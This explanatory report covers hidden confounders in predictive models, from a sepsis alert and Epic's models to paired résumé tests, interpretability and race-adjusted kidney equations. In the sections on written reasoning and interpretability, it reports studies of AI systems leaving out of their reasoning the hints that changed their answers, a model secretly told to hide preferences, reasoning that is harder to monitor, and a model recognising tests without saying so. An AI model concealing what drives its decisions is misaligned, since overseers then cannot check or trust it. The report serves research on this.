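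On 25 October 2019, New York's financial regulator and its health commissioner wrote to UnitedHealth Group, which sold the software under the name Impact Pro. Government Technology reported that they told the company to investigate immediately and to stop using the product unless it could show that the algorithm was free of racial bias and did not "perpetuate racially disparate impacts". Leaving race out of the inputs would not have satisfied that demand.

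### A sepsis alert that followed the doctors

Sepsis contributes to about a third of deaths in American hospitals, and early treatment with antibiotics and fluids saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model to warn of sepsis. Epic built the model, a logistic regression, with data from three health care organisations, and its inputs included whether the patient had received antibiotics. The model gave each patient a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour, and the hospital chose the score that triggered an alert.

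Doctors often order antibiotics because they suspect sepsis, so the order reflects a staff decision, like the ink ring around a mole. It can still predict sepsis well. In one large group of patients at the University of Michigan, doctors ordered antibiotics for 76.4% of those with sepsis. If they had also ordered them for 20% of patients without sepsis (an invented figure), a rule that flagged every patient with an order would have an AUC of ½ (1 + 0.764 − 0.2) = 0.78. But doctors would learn nothing new from an alert based on this rule, because it would flag patients only after they had ordered the antibiotics.

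Andrew Wong and colleagues published an external validation of Epic's model in 2021, using patients at Michigan. They counted only scores from before a patient met the definition of sepsis, and the model did poorly. Its scores often reached the alert threshold only after staff had given antibiotics or measured blood lactate, which doctors check when they suspect sepsis.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) investigated this timing in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, using 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan between 2018 and 2020. Sepsis occurred in 3,766 of them. In about 85% of the sepsis cases, a doctor had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the criteria. They calculated the model's performance three times, each time using the highest score up to a different cutoff.

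| Scores counted | AUC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any of the four orders | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.47 is no better than guessing. The 0.87 figure includes scores from after the patient already had sepsis. When the researchers tested each order separately, the AUC fell furthest, to 0.53, when they counted only scores from before the blood culture order. It barely changed when they used the fluids order as the cutoff.

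The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 doesn't measure only how much the model copied doctors, because less information is available earlier in a stay and any model should do worse. Kamran and colleagues checked this with a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, patients' characteristics and past visits, but no doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The scoring method may have contributed too. Patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of five hours, while patients without it stayed for a median of 86 hours, so they had many more chances to receive a high score.

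The evidence that Epic's model relied on doctors' suspicions is therefore its larger fall (0.15 against 0.09) and the presence of antibiotics among its inputs. These make reliance likely, but the study cannot show how much of the model's performance came from it. It is more certain that, at this hospital, the model could not distinguish patients who would develop sepsis from others when a warning would have been most useful. Results elsewhere varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external validations.

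### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version of its sepsis model, which uses boosted decision trees and can be adjusted to each hospital's patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version addressed earlier criticisms of the method, including the use of antibiotics as an input, and tests it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. The table gives its AUC before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and before doctors had ordered antibiotics, lactate or a culture. The last two columns use a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases at each site.

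| Health system | AUC before the criteria | AUC before doctors acted | Median warning before doctors acted | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 7.1 hours | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 3.4 hours | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.4 hours | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 3.2 hours | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site when the researchers ran both on the same patients, and excluding scores from after the doctors had acted barely lowered its AUC. But it still produces many false alarms. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next 12 hours. The score needed to catch 60% of cases also ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a hospital that used another's threshold could miss many cases or give its staff too many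 alerts.

The study also left out some difficult cases. Following Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if no blood count was available, which removed 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. Every site had first adjusted the model to its own data, so the results are weak evidence of how the model performs at hospitals that skip this step. The study also did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

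The target also still depends on doctors' decisions, because under Sepsis-3, the definition used in this study, an infection counts as suspected only if staff have ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If doctors miss a patient's sepsis, the patient is recorded as not having it, and a correct alert is counted as a false alarm. An alert may also cause the opposite error by prompting a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that make a patient count as a sepsis case. Wong and colleagues consider this unlikely to have inflated the results much, since sepsis rates stayed at their historical level and the new alerts replaced similar old ones.

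The definition may also place the onset of sepsis too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model could therefore predict the official onset a few hours ahead and still alert clinicians after they would have started treatment.

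### Who could have caught the late alerts

Any hospital that used the model could have run Kamran's main test, and Epic could have run it before release. The test requires the scores and the times of doctors' orders, which electronic records already contain, but not the model's formula. It takes some effort, because analysts at Michigan first had to check by hand that they were extracting the orders correctly. A clinician who saw antibiotics on the list of inputs could have raised the question much sooner and would have needed only a conversation to do it.

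Instead, researchers at one hospital published the first evidence about three years after the model's release and the fuller analysis after more than five. Wong and colleagues report that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without testing them on their own patients. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version, but more than 100 organisations still used the original. By then the original's weaknesses were public and the same company offered a replacement, so a hospital would have needed a good reason to keep the original.

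### What American device regulation covers

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some medical software as devices. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded software that advises health professionals if it meets four conditions, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains:

- it does not analyse medical images, or signals from tests and monitors;
- it uses medical information about the patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines;
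- it supports a professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment without directing them;
- the professional can review the basis of each recommendation independently, and so need not rely mainly on the software.

A chest X-ray model fails the first condition, so it is a device. FDA also counts software as a device if it detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and raises an alarm. A doctor responding to an urgent alarm has little time to review the reasons for it and is more likely to trust it too much. Healthcare Innovation's *Could an Effective AI Sepsis Tool Soon Be Widely Commercially Available?* (2024) describes another company's sepsis tool that FDA had authorised. But FDA's guidance is not binding, and a product that counts as a device may not have been through FDA review.

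The Cures Act separately excludes administrative software from the definition of a device, and its examples include population health management and the analysis of past insurance claims to predict future use of care. These examples closely describe the cost-prediction software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, although its scores helped decide who received treatment.

FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software on 6 January 2026 and made a minor correction on 29 January. Under the new guidance, FDA relaxes enforcement for software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, but not for sepsis alarms. On 7 January, FDA also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software, in which it had asked developers to show a valid clinical association between the software's output and the condition in question. Covington's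 *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the 2022 guidance thought it imposed unnecessary conditions and held back innovation. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) calls the January changes a significant shift in FDA's approach.

### What the guidance asks about confounded data

In parts of its 2026 guidance, FDA comes close to asking why a model makes its predictions, though the guidance does not mention confounding. To stay outside device regulation, a developer must use information whose relevance to patient care is supported by accepted sources. FDA also recommends that developers identify the inputs, explain their relevance, and describe the data well enough for a doctor to judge whether the data represent the doctor's own patients. In one example, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram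 counts as a device partly because the doctor cannot see which variables most influenced the recommendation.

These checks might have revealed that a model used a hospital's tag as an input, but they would probably not have stopped a sepsis model from using antibiotics. Antibiotics are clearly relevant to a patient's care, and the problem was when and why doctors ordered them. The same is true of asthma in the pneumonia model.

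The good machine learning practice principles, which FDA published with the Canadian and British regulators in 2021, address confounding more directly. Under these principles, developers should keep training and test data independent in terms of patients, sites and how staff acquired the data. They should also test under clinically relevant conditions, considering important subgroups and possible confounding factors. A developer who followed this advice would report an X-ray model's results for each hospital, and a sepsis model's results for predictions made before treatment. Another principle is that developers should understand the limitations of the reference answers they train and test against, which should lead them to question a target such as cost.

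However, the principles are short and have no legal force of their own. They do not specify which confounders to look for, how to test for them or how much reliance on them is too much. They are also written for medical devices, so they would not have covered the cost-prediction software.

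## General-purpose models: what can be checked at frontier scale

The models described so far each did one job, so a reviewer could compare each model's inputs and target with what experts in the field know about causes. A large language model has neither a fixed list of inputs nor a single task, and many accept images as well as text. Its developer trains a neural network to predict the next word in vast amounts of text, trains it further to follow instructions, and sells access to firms that may use it to screen job applicants, assess loans or answer medical questions.

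Any detail in the input may influence a general-purpose model's answer, including a name, a hobby or a formal writing style. Whether a detail is a legitimate basis for a decision depends on the use. Fluent Spanish matters when hiring an interpreter, but not when hiring a programmer who will never speak it at work. The developer knows the model but can't know every use, and deployers, who know their own use, usually can't see inside the model. There may also be no correct answers to check against, since a firm never learns how well the applicants it rejected would have worked. Most of the evidence on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, therefore comes from experiments that change the input and compare the outputs.

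### Paired résumés

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) ran paired-input tests on language models' hiring decisions. They changed the names on real résumés to suggest a black or white, male or female applicant, and asked the models whether to offer an interview. Every prompt also contained one of four instructions against bias.

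In a simple version of the task, interview rates for black and white applicants differed by no more than about two percentage points. The researchers then added realistic details, such as the company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the gap for Mistral Small, a model whose weights anyone can download, grew from 2 points to 11. Three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gap disappeared when the models reasoned in writing before answering, but came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured black applicants over white applicants and women over men.

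A developer who tested only the simple version would have concluded that the instructions against bias worked. The experiments used four instructions, three companies, two answer formats and an optional 10% rule, which allow 48 versions of a single hiring task. Nobody could have predicted from the simple version which of them would produce a gap. The deployer is better placed than the developer to test for a gap, because it knows the wording it will use.

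Removing names does not hide an applicant's race. Karvonen and Marks added alumni network membership to anonymous résumés, naming either a historically black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one of similar standing (Georgetown or Emory). The models favoured applicants from the black colleges. The colleges may also differ in prestige, so this result alone does not establish that the models responded to race.

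### Editing a model's internal activity

Since instructions were unreliable, Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the influence of race and sex inside the models. At each layer, a language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over texts that suggested a black person and over texts that suggested a white person. The difference between the averages, after adjusting for how much each number normally varies, gave them a direction that represents race. They then moved every piece of text to the midpoint along that direction:

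v′ = v − (v·u − b) u

Here v is the original list, u is the direction scaled to length 1, v·u is the position of v along that direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If one group averages 4 and the other 2, then b is 3, and a résumé at 3.8 moves to 3. The edit moves every résumé to the same point along the direction for race and changes nothing else about the list.

In four downloadable models, the edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test and usually to below 1. It also reduced the gaps between colleges, even though the researchers had found the directions using a separate set of invented texts. This is good evidence that the models had been responding to race and not just to prestige. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell by less than half a point for two models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the other two.

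The method requires access to the model's internal activity, so a firm that rents a commercial model cannot apply it. It also requires someone to name the feature and supply examples. A developer could not leave the edit on for every customer, because a patient's sex may be essential to a medical question. Whether to apply the edit depends on how the model is being used, so the developer and deployer must again exchange information.

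### What written reasoning leaves out

Many models write out a chain of thought, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer. A reviewer who reads these steps can miss illegitimate features, because the steps don't always include the factors that decided the answer. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning behind decisions with clear racial or gender gaps and found no mention of race or sex. They also looked closely at Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning on 63 résumés for which changing the applicant's apparent race or sex had reversed the decision, and again found no mention of either.

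Researchers can measure such omissions by planting hints, because they then know what changed the answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as attached data that gave an answer away. Like a hospital's tag, such a hint can predict the right answer without being a reason for it. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chen's team also found that when training taught a model to exploit hints more often, its reasoning mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

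Young repeated the experiment with 12 downloadable models. Each answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints influenced 10,276 answers, or 29% of those given with a hint. The share of these cases in which the model acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Keywords acknowledging the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a deployer who receives only the answer sees far fewer acknowledgments than a developer who keeps the reasoning. The exact rates are uncertain, since three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

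*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, and that a model may mention a hint that had no influence on it. The paper tests this on three fairly small models. The objection matters for theories of how models reason, but it doesn't much help a reviewer who wants to know whether a lender's model relied on religion. The reviewer can't learn this from reasoning that never mentions religion, even if the reasoning is faithful in some other sense.

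Written reasoning may also be getting less useful. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Developers should still read the reasoning, because a mention of an illegitimate feature is a useful warning, but they cannot assume that a model isn't using such a feature just because it doesn't mention one.

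A developer might use another language model to review the reasoning. *RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) tested reviewers that were not given the right answer and could judge only whether the steps supported the conclusion. The verdict depended on the reviewer. GPT-4o rated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses to criticism as sensible, but the stronger GPT-5.2 found that it often gave in to bad criticism. Models also changed right answers to wrong ones more often on questions about causes than on mathematics (30.1% against 2.1%). Most of the tested models are old, so the figures may not hold for current ones, but they are still a reason for caution about replacing a domain expert with a language model to judge whether a feature has a proper causal link to the outcome.

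### An automated search for unmentioned factors

Karvonen and Marks chose in advance to look for race and sex. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the choice of features as well. Their software shows a language model 30 sample inputs, such as loan applications, and asks it which features might affect the decision. The software then writes two versions of each application, one with the feature and one without, and discards features whose versions also differ in other ways. This step removed 42% of the candidate features.

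The model under test decides on both versions in each pair. The software drops a feature if the model's reasoning cites it in more than 30% of the pairs where the two decisions differ. For each remaining feature, it uses McNemar's test, which counts only the pairs with different decisions, to check whether the model favours one version more often than chance would explain.

The researchers tested seven models on 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. The software found the racial and gender effects that Karvonen and Marks had reported, though they were smaller, at 3 to 5 points in hiring. It also found effects that nobody had suggested. QwQ-32B offered interviews 4 points more often when the résumé included Spanish, although the job description mentioned no language. Gemma 3 27B approved loans 4.8 points more often when the application suggested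 good English, and 4.4 points more often when the writing was formal. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 points more often for applicants from minority religions. For one applicant, changing a single sentence about religion reversed the decision, and the model described the same level of debt as a decisive problem in one version and as acceptable in the other.

Some of these features are not clearly illegitimate. Good English could conceivably help a borrower keep a job, so a lender would have to ask whether that link is real and whether the law permits its use. Arcuschin and colleagues leave that judgement to the people who run the search.

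To test the software, a model was secretly instructed to favour certain features and hide that it was doing so. The software found 34 of the 40 hidden preferences. Preferences that were not planted may be harder to find, and about a third of the effects reported for the seven models had 95% confidence intervals that included zero. The software cannot find a feature that its language model never proposes, and its filter for mentioned features removes some that a lender would want to know about. Grok 4.1 Fast often noted an applicant's heritage and called it "irrelevant to financial underwriting", which counts as a mention even if heritage did affect the decision. A lender could easily avoid this problem by keeping mentioned features in the results.

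### Medical images that a model never saw

A simpler test is to remove the evidence the answer should depend on. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, the New England Journal of Medicine (NEJM) and JAMA. Each came with an image, such as a scan or a photograph of a rash. The table gives the percentage of right answers with and without the images.

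| Model | NEJM, with image | NEJM, without | JAMA, with image | JAMA, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 86.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 | 65.0 | 84.8 | 74.9 |
| OpenAI o3 | 80.9 | 67.0 | 84.8 | 82.7 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 75.9 | 66.5 | 80.5 | 78.4 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 | 37.3 | 69.9 | 68.9 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 33.2 | 25.3 | 38.2 | 32.6 |

A model can legitimately score well without the image when the text describes the patient well enough for a diagnosis. Gu and colleagues therefore picked 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer from the text alone. GPT-5 answered 116 correctly with the images and 66 without them, while guessing among the five options would give 35 on average. GPT-4o got only 3.4% (about 6) right without the images because it often refused to answer, as a doctor would want.

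Without the images, GPT-5 seems to have used the list of options to work out some of the answers. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions, its score without the images fell from 37.7% to 20%, exactly the rate for guessing. With the images, the same change made the questions easier and raised its score from 66.3% to 90.9%. The model may have memorised some of the questions, many of which are online, or learned which diagnoses tend to be right when certain others are listed with them. Neither would help with a real patient, because there would be no list of options to choose from.

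Gu and colleagues also took 40 questions and swapped each image for one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, though they acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to read. GPT-5 still did far better than guessing, so it clearly used the images to some extent, but it read them less well than its ordinary score suggested.

OpenAI has since released stronger models, so the figures describe the state of the art in 2025, but the method still applies. Anyone who advertises a model's score on medical images can run the same questions without the images, for less than the original test cost, and publish both results.

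### Right results with wrong explanations

Developers and scientists also use language models as agents that write programs and analyse data, and these agents can produce the causal explanation that a reviewer would otherwise have to supply. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, tested such explanations with a simulated particle detector buried in ice. The agents had to find a measurement that would distinguish muons from electrons by photon arrival times. In 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6, and 3 of 8 with two Gemini 2.5 models, the agent's result held on the data it presented, but its explanation contradicted those data or claimed more than they showed.

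Three of the runs had the same fault. Each agent calculated the share of photons that arrived in the first fifth or quarter of an event. At 10 metres, this share was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons. The agents attributed the difference to a sharper burst of early light from electrons, but it arose because the electron events had about eight times as many photons, a few of which arrived late and made each event last longer. Suppose most photons arrive within 10 nanoseconds. If the last one arrives after 20 nanoseconds, the first quarter lasts 5 nanoseconds and misses many of them, but if the last one arrives after 100, the first quarter lasts 25 and includes nearly all of them.

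The measurement was therefore largely a proxy for the number of photons. At 25 metres, both particles produced about four photons per event and had the same share, 0.51. When Eulig used a fixed one-nanosecond window at 10 metres, muons had the larger early share (0.37 against 0.17), the opposite of what the agents' explanation implied.

Eulig proposes using an agent's explanation to predict results under conditions the agent did not use to support it, then checking the prediction. This exposed four of the seven faulty explanations. The other three were found only by comparing them with a measurement already known to work, which would not be available for a new problem. Eulig designed both checks after studying the runs, all of which used one simulation, so the results do not show how often the fault occurs or how well the checks would work elsewhere.

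The idea also applies to ordinary models. A developer who says an X-ray model relies on the lungs is predicting that hiding the hospital's tag will not change the model's answers. A failed prediction refutes the explanation, but a successful one does not prove it, because a wrong explanation can yield correct predictions under every condition tried so far.

### How many tests a full search would take

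A paired-input test on a yes-or-no decision needs many pairs when the effect is small. Let d be the share of pairs in which the two decisions differ, and δ the net shift, meaning the difference between the approval rates of the two versions. The number of pairs required is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × d / δ².

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the test's power, its chance of detecting a real shift of that size, at 80%. If 5% of pairs disagree and the net shift is one percentage point, n = 7.84 × 0.05 / 0.0001, or about 3,900 pairs. Of these, about 117 would favour the version with the feature and 78 the version without it.

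Each pair takes two calls to the model. For 50 tasks and 200 features, the total is 3,900 × 2 × 50 × 200 = 78 million calls. At an assumed one cent per call, this would cost $780,000, which a company that develops frontier models could afford. The developer would also need 3,900 realistic inputs for each task, or 195,000 in all.

But these 10,000 tests would produce about 500 false alarms even if none of the features had any effect. Dividing the 5% risk among all the tests, as Arcuschin and colleagues did in their smaller search, raises the number of pairs to about 14,600 per test and the total to about 290 million calls. Features may also matter only in combination, as the company details did in the hiring tests. Two hundred features form 19,900 two-feature combinations, and testing each on 50 tasks would take almost 8 billion calls even without the stricter threshold. The search would have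 to be repeated for the next model.

### What narrows the search

The most effective way to reduce the number of tests is to specify what the model will be used for. A lender that wants to test 20 features in one kind of loan decision needs 156,000 calls, which cost $1,560 at the same assumed price. Testers can choose the features using the law, earlier failures and causal knowledge of the domain. A lender might test religion and the applicant's name, while a hospital might test treatments already under way and marks that identify a ward or scanner.

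Testing only for larger effects also requires fewer pairs. Detecting a net shift of three points takes about 430 pairs, roughly a ninth as many as a shift of one point. The lender has to decide whether it can ignore smaller shifts, given that one point is 10,000 people in a million applications.

Arcuschin and colleagues saved about a third of the calls by testing in stages. They started with 200 inputs per feature, roughly doubled the number at each stage, and stopped testing a feature when it clearly had an effect or had almost no chance of reaching significance. They also cite research that found continuous measures generally more informative than yes-or-no ones. If a model's answer probabilities are available, a tester can learn more from each pair by comparing them.

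None of this helps with a feature that nobody has listed. Language models can propose candidates with little effort, as the example of Spanish shows, and domain experts can add others. A change in the results, such as a sudden fall in approvals in one region, may suggest more. The model's internal activity is another possible source.

### What interpretability can add

Interpretability research tries to explain a network's behaviour by studying what happens inside it. Anthropic's team long aimed mainly to break models down into understandable parts and describe how they work together. In December 2026, Lindsey reported that a complete account had proved difficult and that the team now prefers work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

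Translating internal activity into text has worked better. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One copy turns a list of internal numbers into a written description, and the other reconstructs the numbers from that description alone. Leaving out important information makes the reconstruction worse, so training favours informative descriptions. The descriptions revealed traits that a model had inferred about a user, such as gender or occupation. They also helped Anthropic find cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised that it was being tested without mentioning it in its output.

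A developer could use this tool to see whether a model infers an applicant's race from their college. However, the training does not reward faithful descriptions, and a language model may infer a person's race without relying on it, just as an X-ray network can encode a patient's sex without using it. A description is therefore best treated as a suggestion of what to test with paired inputs. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present preliminary results from a better way to read out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers.

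Some researchers are more hopeful about a full explanation. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata offers the working hypothesis that people can now understand most neurons, the basic units of a network, in models with up to trillions of parameters. Researchers had long believed that networks pack unrelated ideas into the same neuron, partly because one well-known neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata blames much of this on the design of early networks and on weak tools. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) supports the hypothesis with evidence that neurons fit short descriptions and behave predictably. Cammarata is also an author of that study, and both works come from the interpretability company Goodfire, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

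Even if every neuron were correctly described, an expert who judged one every 30 seconds would need more than 8,300 hours, or about four years of full-time work, to review a model with a million neurons. The expert would also need to know what the model is used for, since a neuron that responds to Spanish may be harmless in translation but troubling in hiring. Software could narrow the list to the neurons that most affect a particular decision, which would make the task more like reviewing the pneumonia model's curves.

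Several popular interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025). The paper's title, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, refers to an experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and, using standard statistics, found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions. A developer can guard against meaningless explanations by running the same method on an untrained copy of the model. If the explanation looks just as good there, it is not evidence about the trained model.

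### What a clean result would mean

A paired-input test that finds no effect still gives the deployer a limit on how large the effect is likely to be. If the model decides differently in 5% of 3,900 pairs, with no net shift in approvals, the 95% confidence interval for the change in approval rate runs from about −0.7 to +0.7 percentage points. A lender could then state that mentioning a religion changes its approval rate by less than one percentage point for this model, this prompt and this kind of applicant. It would have to repeat the test if any of these changed.

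Such statements are feasible now for any feature that a tester can name and change without altering much else. Checking after release is also feasible. A lender that reruns 100 of each day's applications with one detail changed will have 3,900 pairs from its real customers in 39 days. Developers can also monitor a model's outputs, its reasoning and some of its internal activity, although the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

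Developers cannot currently prove that a frontier model relies on no illegitimate features. The possible features and their combinations are endless, the model's uses keep changing, and each test covers only the features someone thought to vary. At the assumed price, a deployer can rule out a large effect of religion on its loan decisions for less than $100 in model calls, but it cannot get the same assurance about features nobody has thought to test.

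## Race in kidney equations and the duty to look for suspect inputs

Checking a model against experts' causal knowledge works only if the experts are right. For more than 20 years, the standard equations for estimating kidney function raised the result for Black patients, and kidney specialists recommended them. The equations are short regression formulas rather than AI, but researchers fitted them to patient data much as a developer trains a model. Race was a visible input, so anyone who looked could have questioned it.

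### How the multiplier worked

The glomerular filtration rate (GFR) is the volume of fluid the kidneys filter from the blood each minute, adjusted for body size. Measuring it directly takes hours, so doctors usually estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that muscles release and kidneys remove. A high level in the blood suggests the kidneys are filtering slowly, but it can also mean the patient has a lot of muscle.

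In 1999, researchers developing the MDRD equation found that Black participants had a higher measured GFR, on average, than white participants of the same age and sex with the same creatinine level. They added a multiplier for Black patients, citing earlier studies that had found greater average muscle mass in Black people. The 2009 CKD-EPI equation also included a multiplier for Black patients, set at 1.159. KDIGO, which writes international guidelines for kidney care, recommended that equation in 2012.

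For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, the 2009 equation and its 2021 replacement are

2009: GFR = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^(−1.209) × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black

2021: GFR = 142 × (creatinine / 0.9)^(−1.200) × 0.9938^age

For a 50-year-old Black man with a creatinine level of 3.6, creatinine divided by 0.9 is 4. The 2009 equation therefore starts with 141 × 0.187 × 0.704, or 18.6, and multiplying by 1.159 raises this to 21.5. The 2021 equation gives 142 × 0.189 × 0.733, or 19.7.

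| Equation | Recorded as Black | Not recorded as Black |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 21.5 | 18.6 |
| 2021 | 19.7 | 19.7 |

In the United States, an adult starts building up waiting time for a donated kidney when his GFR is 20 or lower, or when he starts dialysis. Under the 2009 equation, this man would not yet qualify, but a white man with the same blood test would. The equation gave a Black patient an estimate of 23.2 when it would have given anyone else with the same test result 20. If his estimate then fell by 3 points a year, he would start building up waiting time about 13 months later.

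Ahmed and colleagues measured the effect of the race multiplier in 2021 at a large Boston health system. Without it, a third of 2,225 Black patients with kidney disease would have moved to a more severe stage. Kidney function estimates for 64 patients would have fallen from above 20 to 20 or below, and doctors had not referred any of these 64 for a transplant.

### The replacement and the corrected waiting times

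In September 2021, a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended the new equation. Inker and colleagues, who developed it, had compared several versions with directly measured GFR. The table gives the median error of each.

| Equation | Black participants | Other participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with the multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
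| 2009, multiplier deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
| 2021, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

Refitting was better than deleting the multiplier, but it did not make the estimates more accurate overall. The typical error for Black patients stayed about the same size and changed direction, while the error for everyone else grew. A white man of 50 with a creatinine level of 3.6 now gets an estimate of 19.7 instead of 18.6, so he would qualify for the waiting list slightly later. An estimate that is too low can also harm Black patients, because doctors reduce or withhold some drugs when the kidneys seem weak. The case for the change therefore rested partly on which errors do more harm and on whether race should affect a patient's care at all. Adding a second blood test, for cystatin C, a protein whose level depends less on muscle, gave more accurate results with smaller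 differences between the groups.

The US transplant network banned race-based estimates for its waiting list in July 2022. It gave hospitals a year from January 2023 to find Black candidates whom the old equations had delayed and to backdate their waiting time. By mid-March 2024, more than 14,300 candidates had gained an average of two years of waiting time, according to the United Network for Organ Sharing, which ran the system. More than 2,800 of them had received a transplant.

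### Why a check against expert opinion would have passed it

A reviewer who checked the 2009 equation against domain knowledge would have found a biological explanation in the literature and, from 2012, an international guideline that supported the equation. The asthma score in the pneumonia model was easier to question, because it contradicted what doctors already believed about asthma.

The reviewer could still have tested the explanation. If race was a proxy for muscle, measuring muscle should have made race unnecessary. When Hsu and colleagues tried this in 2021, they accounted for body composition and several other influences on creatinine, but estimates that left out race were still systematically wrong. The difference in the data was real, but muscle explained at most part of it, and nobody had established its cause.

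The multiplier was also a crude way to adjust for muscle, since it applied to a thin Black man but not to a white bodybuilder. A patient with one Black parent and one white parent could get a kidney function estimate of 21.5 or 18.6 from the same blood sample, depending on which race was recorded. A useful review would have examined how strong the evidence for the causal link was and whether the link held for individual patients, as well as whether specialists accepted it.

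### Causal humility

*Causal Humility* (Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues, October 2026) addresses disputed causes of this kind in claims about fairness, such as a lender's claim that race has no causal influence on its decisions. It proposes that the authority given to such a claim should match the evidence for it. Under this proposal, analysts should disclose any assumption or omission that could change the conclusion, and allow for defensible rival causal accounts. They may also report that the evidence leaves the question unresolved. An institution should then act in proportion to the evidence and the stakes.

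The researchers used three standard methods to infer causal graphs from the same public income dataset. The first found a direct arrow from sex to salary and several indirect paths. The second also found the direct arrow from sex but no path from race. The third found a clear path only from marital status. An analyst who used only the second method could truthfully report finding no path from race to salary, but race could still affect salary, because the data do not record discrimination or inherited wealth.

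Zanna and colleagues suggest recording all this on a Causal Card, which rates each claim as stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved. A card for the 2009 kidney equation might have looked like this:

| Part of the card | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Black patients have a higher GFR at the same creatinine level because they have more muscle |
| Main assumption | A patient's recorded race is a fair guide to his muscle mass |
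| Rival accounts | Diet, other influences on creatinine, or differences in how the studies recruited participants |
| Status | Assumption-sensitive |
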